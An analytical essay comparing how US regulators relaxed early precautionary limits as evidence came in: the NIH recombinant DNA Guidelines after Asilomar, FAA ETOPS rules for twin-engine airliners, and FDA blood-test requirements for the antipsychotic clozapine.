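The required levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Experiments with primate DNA needed the strictest containment, because the genes might work in people and the tissue might contain viruses that infect them. Experiments with plant DNA needed much less. DNA from a harmless bacterium that already exchanges genes with *E. coli* in nature needed only P1 and EK1, since the experiment was unlikely to create a combination that had not already occurred in nature.

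The 1976 rules let a project move to looser conditions as its own results came in. A researcher who wanted to isolate a chicken gene, for example, usually began with a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the bird's DNA and putting the mixture of fragments into bacteria. This required P3 and EK2 because nobody knew what else was in the mixture. A researcher who first purified the wanted fragment to 99%, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could drop one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, a researcher who isolated a single line of bacteria, studied it thoroughly and found it free of harmful genes could continue at P2 and EK1.

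The same shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few P4 facilities could do it.

The Guidelines ruled out six kinds of experiment altogether:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from tumour viruses of moderate risk
- deliberately inserting genes for very potent toxins, such as those of botulism or diphtheria
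- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, where this could undermine treatment
- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee granted an exception

Britain published its own rules the same year and prohibited no experiments outright.

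The American rules bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies adopted them. Private companies did not have to follow them, but most did.

### What researchers learned about the danger

Specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review what was known about K-12. Talbot reports that they agreed that the strain is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease.

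Much of this knowledge predated the rules. Two British scientists had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the Guidelines especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who better understood how improbable a K-12 epidemic was. The strict period therefore produced less new information than its length suggests, and part of the loosening came from consulting people the organisers could have consulted more fully in 1975.

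Other evidence came from experiments with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals but does not appear to infect people. It was a good test of the fear about tumour viruses because researchers could check whether its DNA infected mice, its normal host. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, gave animals the virus's DNA without the surrounding virus particle. When injected into mice, the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus, though the average infective dose was still only between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, roughly a thousand times that dose or more, did not become infected. Cutting open the ring of viral DNA, as researchers do before splicing it, reduced its infectivity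 about fivefold.

These direct measurements suggest that swallowing loose viral DNA carries little risk. But a living bacterium could keep copying the DNA inside the gut, so it also mattered how long K-12 survives in people. Late in 1979, after the NIH advisory committee had voted to loosen the rules for K-12, a dissenting member objected that weakened strains had survived in volunteers at higher levels than predicted. He added that nobody had tested whether these strains passed genes to the bacteria that make up most of the gut's population, and he thought the polyoma work was reason for more concern.

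Opponents sued in May 1977 to stop the polyoma study, and NIH did not win the case until March 1978. The Guidelines also hindered the study, because they required a P4 laboratory for inserting DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli* while no EK3 system existed. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

### From lower levels to exemption

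Fredrickson thought the Guidelines clearly needed revising within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised annual reviews but had not set out how to change the rules. Fredrickson had avoided the elaborate procedures of regulatory agencies to keep the rules flexible, but without an agreed procedure, opponents could challenge each change as improper. NIH published a proposed revision in September 1977 and held hearings, then published a rewritten version in July 1978 with an environmental assessment and held another hearing.

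In December 1978, NIH published new Guidelines that lowered the containment levels for most experiments, exempted some classes that it judged least hazardous, and set out a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it for comment, the advisory committee would debate it in public, and the NIH director would decide. NIH then revised the Guidelines about every three months.

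*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for the US Congress, lists the main relaxations of the rules. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment required for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers using the strain notify only a local safety committee. It lowered requirements again that November. In July 1981, after representatives of the local committees asked for further changes, NIH entirely exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. About 80% of all studies used K-12, so this decision exempted most of the field. The chicken experiment that had needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened strain in 1976 was now exempt.

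In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal by David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the Guidelines a voluntary code. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and opened the Asilomar conference. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and to retain advance review of certain experiments. NIH adopted that version that April.

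Congress could have slowed the loosening of the rules. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have created new regulatory powers, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, exempting E. coli K-12 might have required another act of Congress. NIH could loosen its rules every few months because they were guidelines, not laws, and it began only after adopting a procedure for revising them.

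### Critics on both sides

Watson had signed the letter that asked for the pause, but at Asilomar seven months later he called for lifting it without imposing the strict categories of restriction that one working group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who also voted against the final statement, feared that the proposals would become law. Researchers whose experiments fell into the highest hazard class would have to do them in special facilities, which were scarce.

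Watson turned out to be right that most of this work posed little danger, but he made his case more than two years before Falmouth, when his colleagues thought the evidence too thin. The critics had a stronger case about delay. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimated in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. He thought the lack of a process for revising the rules may have done more damage than their initial strictness.

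Other critics thought the rules too weak, or distrusted the people who had written them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

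Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local regulation enabled, rather than hindered, the commercial biotechnology industry around Boston. The region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. This is good evidence that the rules did not drive the industry away, but weaker evidence that they helped, since the universities would have attracted firms anyway.

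A more basic complaint was that scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter calling for a longer pause until the public could take part in the decisions, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, quotes this remark as evidence that the pause was partly meant to build trust. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that many people were thinking beyond laboratory accidents and saw the research as a step towards redesigning human beings.

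In 1978 NIH enlarged the advisory committee to 25 voting members and required at least six of them to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee also had to include two people from outside the institution. These changes gave outsiders a say in how to apply the safety rules, but the advisory committee left some larger questions to others. In June 1982 it declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, on the grounds that an international treaty already did. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the treaty took effect a month after Asilomar, and contrast the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which was an agreement among states.

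### Reading a safe record

By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard.

The safety record after July 1981, when NIH exempted most work with K-12, is better evidence of whether containment was needed than the record before it. While the rules applied, accidents would have been unlikely whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. If containment had been preventing harm, accidents should have become more likely after the exemption. When Fredrickson looked back in 1991, none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. Together with the Falmouth review and the polyoma results, this is strong evidence that ordinary work with K-12 had never needed special containment.

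The record provides much less evidence about experiments that NIH continued to restrict. A slow harm, such as a small increase in cancer, would also have been hard to trace to a laboratory. The record also doesn't cover later uses of the technique in patients. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

Walters found that industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their policies roughly in parallel, which limits what can be learned by comparing strict countries with lenient ones. The countries also did not set their rules independently. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in producing guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

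Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar must disregard both the later safety record and the later benefits, since nobody there knew of either. The pause was reasonable by that standard, because it was short and covered only named experiments, and the scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm. The high containment levels of 1976 are also defensible for tumour viruses and toxin genes. They are harder to defend for ordinary animal DNA in K-12, given what infection specialists could have told the people who set them. They are hardest to defend for the eighteen months after Falmouth, when they still applied even though the specialists had agreed that the strain was harmless.

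## Twin-engine airliners over oceans: limits tied to measured reliability

NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA largely because specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain had been harmless all along. US regulators loosened their limits on twin-engine airliners because engines became much more reliable, although the danger had been real when they set the limits.

A twin-engine airliner can keep flying if one engine fails, but it has to land before the other one fails. Regulators therefore limit how far these aircraft may fly from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine. ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations) is the system of permissions for exceeding the basic 60-minute limit.

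### The 60-minute rule

In 1953 US regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, traces the rule to the poor record of piston engines, which in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 hours. At that rate, a twin-engine aircraft that is an hour from an airport when one engine fails will lose both about once in 8 million flight hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would fly that many hours in 16 years. More powerful piston engines also failed more often, so a large aircraft was safer with four modest engines than with two big ones.

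The rule had little effect on airlines at first, because twin-engine aircraft lacked the range to cross oceans. Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines and proved far more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted three-engine jets in 1964 but kept the rule for twins.

Other countries were less strict. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recommended a limit of 90 minutes from an airport with all engines running, which is about as far as an aircraft flies in 120 minutes on one engine. Under that rule, airlines began flying the twin-engine Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic in 1976. The following year the FAA allowed twins in the Caribbean, where there were many airports and the weather was mild, to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport.

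### What earned a longer limit

When Boeing asked the FAA in 1980 to relax the rule further, the agency's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. His main concern was whether a single engine could also power the electrical and hydraulic systems and keep ice off the aircraft. Boeing responded by adding a fourth electrical generator to its 767 and improving fire suppression in the cargo bays. DeSantis reports that these changes had softened Helms's opposition by the time he left in January 1984.

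TWA flew the first passenger flight under the draft ETOPS rules in February 1985, from Boston to Paris, with a limit of 75 minutes. That June the FAA issued a circular allowing up to 120 minutes, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the circulars into regulations, describes what manufacturers and airlines had to show. The shutdown rates in the table cover all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine combination.

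| Limit | Manufacturer | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes (1985) | Backup systems, normally 250,000 engine hours in service, and fixes for known causes of shutdowns; from 1988, about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | A year of flying that aircraft with those engines |
| 180 minutes (1988) | 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a year of service at 120 minutes | A year of flying it at 120 minutes |
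| 180 minutes at entry into service (Boeing 777, 1995) | Design analysis and extensive tests in place of service experience | Equivalent experience or other evidence that the FAA accepted |
| Beyond 180 minutes (2007) | 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and systems able to last the whole diversion | Satellite voice communication and a plan for rescuing stranded passengers, among other things |

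DeSantis dates the 0.05 threshold to a 1984 draft circular. But the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the 2007 rule, states that the agency approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard for engine reliability. Its engineers identified each cause of engine trouble and required a fix. The revised circular added the numerical standard at the end of 1988. The first extension to 120 minutes therefore depended more on engineers' judgement than the later thresholds suggest.

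With the 777, regulators had to decide whether tests could replace experience in service. Boeing had to show it had removed the flaws that caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, test the engines and maintenance procedures in conditions like those of long flights, and run a system for finding and correcting problems before and after the aircraft entered service. The FAA accepted this evidence. European regulators initially allowed the 777 only 120 minutes and asked airlines for a year of experience before granting 180.

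In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when bad weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule let twins go further in some parts of the world. In 2014 European authorities approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes, or about 2,500 nautical miles on one engine, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*.

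### The two-engine calculation

If each engine on a twin-engine airliner shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, it shuts down once every 50,000 hours on average. On a ten-hour flight the two engines run for a combined 20 hours, so the chance that one shuts down is 20 ÷ 50,000, or 4 in 10,000. If the crew then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine also shuts down is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both shut down, 2.4 in 100 million.

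The same calculation for other limits shows why regulators could allow longer diversions without increasing this risk. The piston-engine row is only for comparison, since twin-engine airliners of that period did not make such flights.

| Engines and diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Double failures per 100 million ten-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines of 1952, 60 minutes | 0.25 | 125 |
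| 120-minute threshold | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180-minute threshold | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 370 minutes at the FAA's 2007 threshold | 0.01 | 1.2 |

The risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate, because both engines have to fail. A 180-minute diversion is 50% longer than a 120-minute one, but the lower shutdown rate still cuts the overall risk by about three quarters.

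The FAA's 2003 proposal used a similar formula, which multiplied the length of the route by the average distance to an airport and the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 allows either distance to quadruple at the same risk. The FAA concluded that at 0.01, independent engine failures no longer justified limiting diversions, and that other systems, such as cargo fire suppression, should set the limit. European regulators were more cautious and proposed a sliding scale that required a rate of 0.014 for three-hour diversions and 0.01 for ten-hour ones.

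The three-hour figure overstates the danger for most of a flight, because the aircraft is usually closer to an airport than the limit requires. A larger error comes from assuming that the two engine failures are independent.

### Causes that stop every engine

Even a rare shared cause can produce more double engine failures than independent faults do. If 1 in 10,000 shutdowns has a cause that also stops the other engine, and the chance of a shutdown on each flight is 4 in 10,000, shared causes add 4 double failures per 100 million flights, compared with the 2.4 calculated for independent failures.

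Such failures had already happened. In 1983 a ground crew made a mistake in converting units and sent an Air Canada 767 off with half the fuel it needed. Both engines stopped, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed at a former air base in Gimli, Manitoba. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost its fuel through a leak the crew had not recognised, and glided to the Azores. A three-engine Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all its engines after mechanics incorrectly fitted the detectors that check engine oil for metal particles.

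Extra engines do little to protect against these causes. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* describes a Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash near Anchorage in 1989 and lost all four engines, though the crew restarted them and landed safely. One engine's failure can also lead to another's, if the remaining engine has to work harder and a worn part in it breaks.

The ETOPS rules address these causes. Airlines must avoid having one person service both engines at the same time, so that a single mistake is less likely to disable both. They must monitor engine condition and oil use, and load enough fuel for a diversion after the cabin loses pressure, when the aircraft has to descend and burns fuel faster. The 2007 rule also required an alert that warns pilots of low fuel while they can still reach an airport. But existing twin-engine types could fly routes up to 180 minutes from an airport without the alert,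 although the Gimli landing had exposed the problem 24 years earlier.

Crews also divert because of fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure, however many engines the aircraft has. *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987) found general agreement that some of the ETOPS requirements should apply to all long-range airliners. In 2007, the FAA imposed fuel, fire-suppression and planning requirements on passenger aircraft with three or four engines flying more than 180 minutes from an airport.

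Operators of three- and four-engine aircraft objected that the new requirements were costly and that 35 years of safe flying showed they were unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were flying more often over remote regions while diversion airports there were closing. It cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight, the aircraft would not have enough fuel to reach its destination or return to its starting point. Few flights had faced that danger, so the lack of past accidents was weak evidence about it. However, the FAA exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule and dropped the proposed ETOPS maintenance programme for three- and four-engine passenger aircraft.

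### Too strict or too loose

The limits forced airlines to fly what Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* calls "doglegs" across the Atlantic, or use larger aircraft with more engines. TWA's first ETOPS flight saved only 76 nautical miles compared with a route under the 60-minute rule. TWA saved more by changing aircraft, since the 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 less than the L-1011 that usually flew the route. Manufacturers also pointed to flights abroad, and Boeing listed thirteen countries that had allowed some form of extended twin-engine flights between 1980 and 1985.

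Pilots' groups were more sceptical. A representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association argued in 1983 that statistics could not justify what amounted to single-engine passenger flights over water. The international pilots' federation would accept extended flights if twins were at least as safe as three- and four-engine long-range aircraft, and it wanted requirements for those aircraft too. McDonnell Douglas called ETOPS a "totally new risk" that economic gains could never justify. It had a commercial reason to object, because it sold the three-engine DC-10 and had no long-range twin.

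*Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) quotes the safety analyst Robert Besco, who objected that losing one engine should not put an aircraft into an emergency. The two-engine calculation does not address this objection, because Besco was questioning whether an airliner should ever depend on its last engine for hours. In 2003 a United Airlines 777 over the Pacific flew for 177 minutes on one engine before landing safely in Hawaii. Supporters could cite the flight as proof that ETOPS worked, and critics could cite it as an example of the risk they had warned about.

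### What the safety record can show

Early ETOPS flights went less smoothly than later ones. Between May 1985 and December 1986, Boeing counted 25 incidents on about 13,000 ETOPS flights by 767s. Of the 25, 21 led to the aircraft turning back or diverting, and only six occurred more than 60 minutes from an airport. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months. Some of these problems came from maintenance mistakes that let oil run out.

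Twins had made more than 5.5 million ETOPS flights since 1985, according to a 2007 Boeing magazine article reproduced in AeroSavvy's *Significant Changes* (2015). DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. He excluded the Air France A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, because investigators blamed faulty airspeed sensors and pilot error. He also excluded a British Airways 777 that crashed just short of a London runway in 2008, because it was landing. The second exclusion is more debatable, because ice in the fuel system had cut power to both engines, and the same failure over an ocean could have been much worse.

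Even 5.5 million flights without a double engine failure would barely test the two-engine calculation. At the calculated rate of 2.4 double failures per 100 million flights, the expected number in that many flights is only about 0.13. If the true rate were five times as high, the chance of seeing none would still be slightly above half.

Single-engine shutdowns are common enough that the FAA could see whether engines were improving without waiting for a crash. In the 250,000 engine hours it normally wanted before approving an aircraft, engines at the threshold of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours would shut down about 12 times, and engines at 0.02 about 5 times. Before ETOPS, the FAA had considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA gives the ETOPS design and maintenance requirements much of the credit, though jet engines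 had been improving before 1985 too, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the rules.

### Thresholds and withdrawal

Once the FAA had published a reliability standard, manufacturers knew what they had to achieve to get a longer limit, and airlines gained some protection against new demands. At first the agency repeatedly required changes to aircraft it had already approved, without public review, and airlines complained. In 1990 it agreed to stop adding requirements unless an aircraft's engines missed the reliability target or another unsafe condition appeared. In those cases it had to impose the requirements through its formal process for ordering safety repairs.

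The FAA still had to define carefully what counted as a shutdown. If a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on to clear a fault, the FAA counts it as a shutdown even if the engine then runs normally. If an engine keeps running but produces too little thrust, the FAA does not count it, although the crew may have lost much of its use. The shutdown rate can therefore be low even when some engines have had serious trouble.

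The FAA can withdraw approval from an aircraft type if its engines prove unsafe. If one airline's maintenance is at fault, it can shorten or revoke that airline's permission without restricting the others. But a small airline's shutdown rate can be misleading. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, above the 0.01 limit, and keeps it there for twelve months. Airlines with small fleets feared losing permission because of one chance failure. The FAA responded that it would not revoke permission on the rate alone. It first requires the airline to investigate and correct the cause, and considers withdrawal if the shutdowns point to a persistent problem in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights.

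Under the FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008), a twin-engine airliner still needs ETOPS approval to fly a route that goes more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport.

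## Clozapine: a medicine tied to blood tests from 1989 to 2025

The FAA let twin-engine airliners fly further from airports as engines became more reliable. Medicines in the United States start under a stricter limit, because a company may not sell a new drug until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA also restricts some drugs after approval. From 1989 to 2025 it allowed clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, only under a programme meant to tie each prescription to a recent blood test. Researchers learned in those years that most of the danger falls in the first few months of treatment, although the drug itself did not become safer.

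### Proof before sale

In 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug caused missing or shortened limbs and other severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide before the company withdrew it in late 1961. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the applicant for better evidence that it was safe.

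Since 1938, US law had required companies to show that their drugs were safe. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which also required companies to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously they could go ahead if the agency didn't object in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments did patients more harm than good. He used earlier data to forecast how many new drugs companies would introduce for a market of a given size. Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it, a fall that his forecast did not predict. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

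In the same year, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the new drugs available in the United States and Britain. Of those introduced between 1962 and 1971 in the fields he studied, 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. The difference became known as the drug lag.

Defenders of the law replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. It also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research became less productive in Britain too, but by less than in the United States, so the law probably explains part of the decline. By 1984, an FDA review of drugs sold before 1962 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which undermines the claim that few of them were useless. Earlier access to new drugs also exposes patients to side effects earlier. The heart drug practolol, which Britain approved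 in 1970 and the FDA never approved, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

Counting drugs doesn't show how many patients a delay harmed, since a missing drug may be a near copy of one already on sale. Clozapine is a better test of the critics' argument because no other drug does the same job.

### A withdrawn drug returns

Schizophrenia causes hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking, and about a third of people who have it do not improve enough on ordinary drugs. Clozapine helps many of them, but it can cause agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of the infection-fighting white blood cells called neutrophils, which can make an ordinary infection fatal. Doctors now usually call this condition severe neutropenia and define it as fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood.

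Clozapine went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s, and in 1975 Finnish authorities reported a cluster of agranulocytosis cases. By the usual figures, repeated in the review *Efficacy and safety of clozapine in psychotic disorders*, 17 of 2,660 Finnish patients developed the condition and eight died. Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* that the 17 included milder cases, and count ten cases of agranulocytosis, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000 patients. By either count, the drug killed between 1 in 300 and 1 in 450 of these patients. Its maker withdrew it in almost all countries.

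The case for bringing clozapine back came from a trial by Kane and colleagues (1988) in patients who had not improved on at least three other antipsychotics. Of those who took clozapine, 30% improved, compared with 4% of those who took chlorpromazine, an older drug. The FDA approved clozapine the next year, with conditions. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, a presentation by FDA staff (Farchione, 2024), describes them. Patients had to have a blood test every week while they took the drug and for four weeks afterwards. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a registry, and pharmacies could supply only enough tablets for a limited number of days at a time. If a patient's neutrophil count fell below 1,500 per microlitre, the doctor had to interrupt treatment. If it fell below 1,000, the patient had to stop and went on a national list of people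 who could never take clozapine again.

Psychiatrists summed up the arrangement as "no blood, no drug". It was strict, but the realistic alternative in 1989 was no clozapine at all.

### Fewer tests, more paperwork

The FDA loosened the rules in steps, after consulting outside advisers in 1997 and again in 2003.

| Year | Blood tests | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Weekly throughout treatment | Registry, limited supplies, permanent exclusion below 1,000 neutrophils |
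| 1998 | Weekly for six months, then every two weeks | |
| 2005 | Weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, then every four weeks | |
| 2015 | Same intervals | Lower thresholds, no exclusion list, one shared registry |
| 2025 | Same intervals, as advice | No registry and no proof of a test before the pharmacy supplies the drug |

A patient who took clozapine for ten years needed about 520 tests under the first schedule, 273 under the second and 156 under the third.

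The 2015 thresholds addressed a different problem, false positives. Doctors could continue treatment until neutrophil counts fell below 1,000, or below 500 in people whose counts are naturally low. *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*, a British guideline, explains that many people of African or Middle Eastern ancestry have low counts for a harmless genetic reason. Under the old threshold, counts that were normal for them had been a warning sign.

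Other patients had to stop taking clozapine because of brief dips in their neutrophil count that the drug may not have caused. Taylor and colleagues searched the records of a London mental health service and found 23 episodes recorded as agranulocytosis in people taking clozapine. Only nine met their definition of a life-threatening case, and in most of the others the count soon returned to normal. Weekly blood tests would find some dips like these in anyone, whether or not they took clozapine.

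When the FDA relaxed the medical rules in 2015, it also added paperwork. It replaced six manufacturers' registries, which had accumulated as generic versions of clozapine came on sale, with a single programme, a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). About 50,000 prescribers and 28,000 pharmacies had to study the official materials, pass a test and become certified.

The system never worked as designed. Technical faults disrupted patients' access to clozapine within months, and the FDA postponed the deadlines. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the registry required a current blood result before each supply. The FDA did not enforce that requirement. Doctors may have tested some of these patients without entering the results.

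In 2021 the FDA tried to ease the burden by letting prescribers report results once a month. The manufacturers moved to a new contractor at the same time, and everyone had to enrol again. The new system opened on November 15, according to a timeline from the Clozapine Product Manufacturers Group (2024). Four days later, after long waits on the helpline and many patients having trouble getting their tablets, the FDA allowed pharmacies to supply clozapine without the registry's authorisation. That permission was still in force three years later, when the FDA estimated that 25 to 35% of patients might be outside the programme, according to The Hospitalist.

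### What the blood tests could catch

Alvir and colleagues (1993) studied 11,555 Americans who started clozapine under the original rules. Seventy-three of them developed agranulocytosis, 61 within the first three months, and two died. The review *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* gives the study's estimate of the risk as 0.8% after one year and 0.91% after a year and a half.

About 1 in 5,800 of these patients died of agranulocytosis, a small fraction of the Finnish rate, although the condition was at least as common. Two of the 73 Americans who developed it died, compared with seven of Taylor's ten Finns. One would expect this difference if blood tests caught the condition early enough for doctors to stop the drug, but better treatment of infections and doctors who knew what to look for probably account for some of it.

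Later research confirmed that the risk is highest early in treatment. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* (Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, 2025), a statement by European psychiatrists and pharmacologists, describes a meta-analysis of 108 studies covering 448,647 users. About 0.9% of users developed agranulocytosis and one in 7,700 died of it. The first 18 weeks accounted for 84% of cases, and the first year for 89%. *Risk factors associated with blood dyscrasia during clozapine treatment*, a more recent review, found that the share of cases in the first 18 weeks ranged from 62.5% to 89.6% across ten studies. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* describes a cohort of 8,263 people in which the rate of serious neutropenia among new users fell from 2.45 per 100 person-years in the first year to 0.27 in the second and 0.16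 after that.

The risk of agranulocytosis falls with time on clozapine but does not disappear. A Finnish study of 14,037 clozapine users, which Verdoux and colleagues also cite, compared them with people one to two years into treatment with another antipsychotic. The clozapine users' odds of agranulocytosis were 36 times as high in their first six months on the drug, and still about four times as high after four and a half years. Those later odds are similar to the odds in the first six months on other antipsychotics, for which regulators require no blood tests.

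Verdoux and colleagues add that agranulocytosis was equally common before and after monitoring began, and is no rarer in countries with stricter rules. This is weak evidence against testing, because blood tests let doctors detect the loss of white cells in time to act, but cannot stop clozapine from causing it. Any benefit should therefore appear as fewer deaths.

The speed of the illness is stronger evidence against monthly tests. In the nine London cases, neutrophils took an average of 8.4 days, and never more than 15, to fall from a normal level to below 500. If a patient has a test every 28 days and the fall starts at a random time, there is about a 30% chance that a test happens during an 8.4-day fall. Even then, the count may look acceptable on the day. Weekly tests are much more likely to catch the fall, and all nine cases occurred within the first 18 weeks, when patients were having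 weekly tests. The monthly tests, which patients complained of having for life, were therefore the least likely to help.

### Patients who went without

In 2023 about 148,000 Americans filled a prescription for clozapine outside hospital, according to Farchione. The FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans had treatment-resistant schizophrenia, so at most about 18% of them were getting the only drug approved for their condition.

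Some of the others would have refused clozapine or tolerated it badly, since it can also cause seizures, severe constipation and inflammation of the heart. But for many, going without it was dangerous. Wimberley and colleagues (2017) followed 2,370 Danes with treatment-resistant schizophrenia and found that their death rate was 1.88 times as high while they were not taking clozapine as while they were. Most of that difference came from periods when patients took no antipsychotic. The comparison with other antipsychotics was too uncertain to show whether death rates differed between them and clozapine, and doctors may also have avoided prescribing clozapine to people who were already physically ill.

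A randomised trial avoids that problem. It compared clozapine with olanzapine, another antipsychotic, over two years in patients at high risk of suicide. In the clozapine group, 24% attempted suicide or entered hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% in the olanzapine group. Among 7,700 such patients, about 600 fewer would have either outcome on clozapine, while roughly one would be expected to die from agranulocytosis. This comparison overstates clozapine's advantage, because most patients are at lower risk of suicide than those in the trial and agranulocytosis is only one of the drug's fatal side effects. But the gap is so wide that a rule that deters many patients from taking clozapine is hard to defend unless it prevents many deaths.

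Families described how the programme deterred people. Briefing slides from the Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance (2023), a patient group, list families' complaints that they could not find a doctor willing to prescribe clozapine, that laboratories and pharmacies made mistakes, and that they had to stockpile tablets in case the next supply did not arrive. In February 2023 professional associations with 54,000 members asked the FDA to end the programme or reduce it to education.

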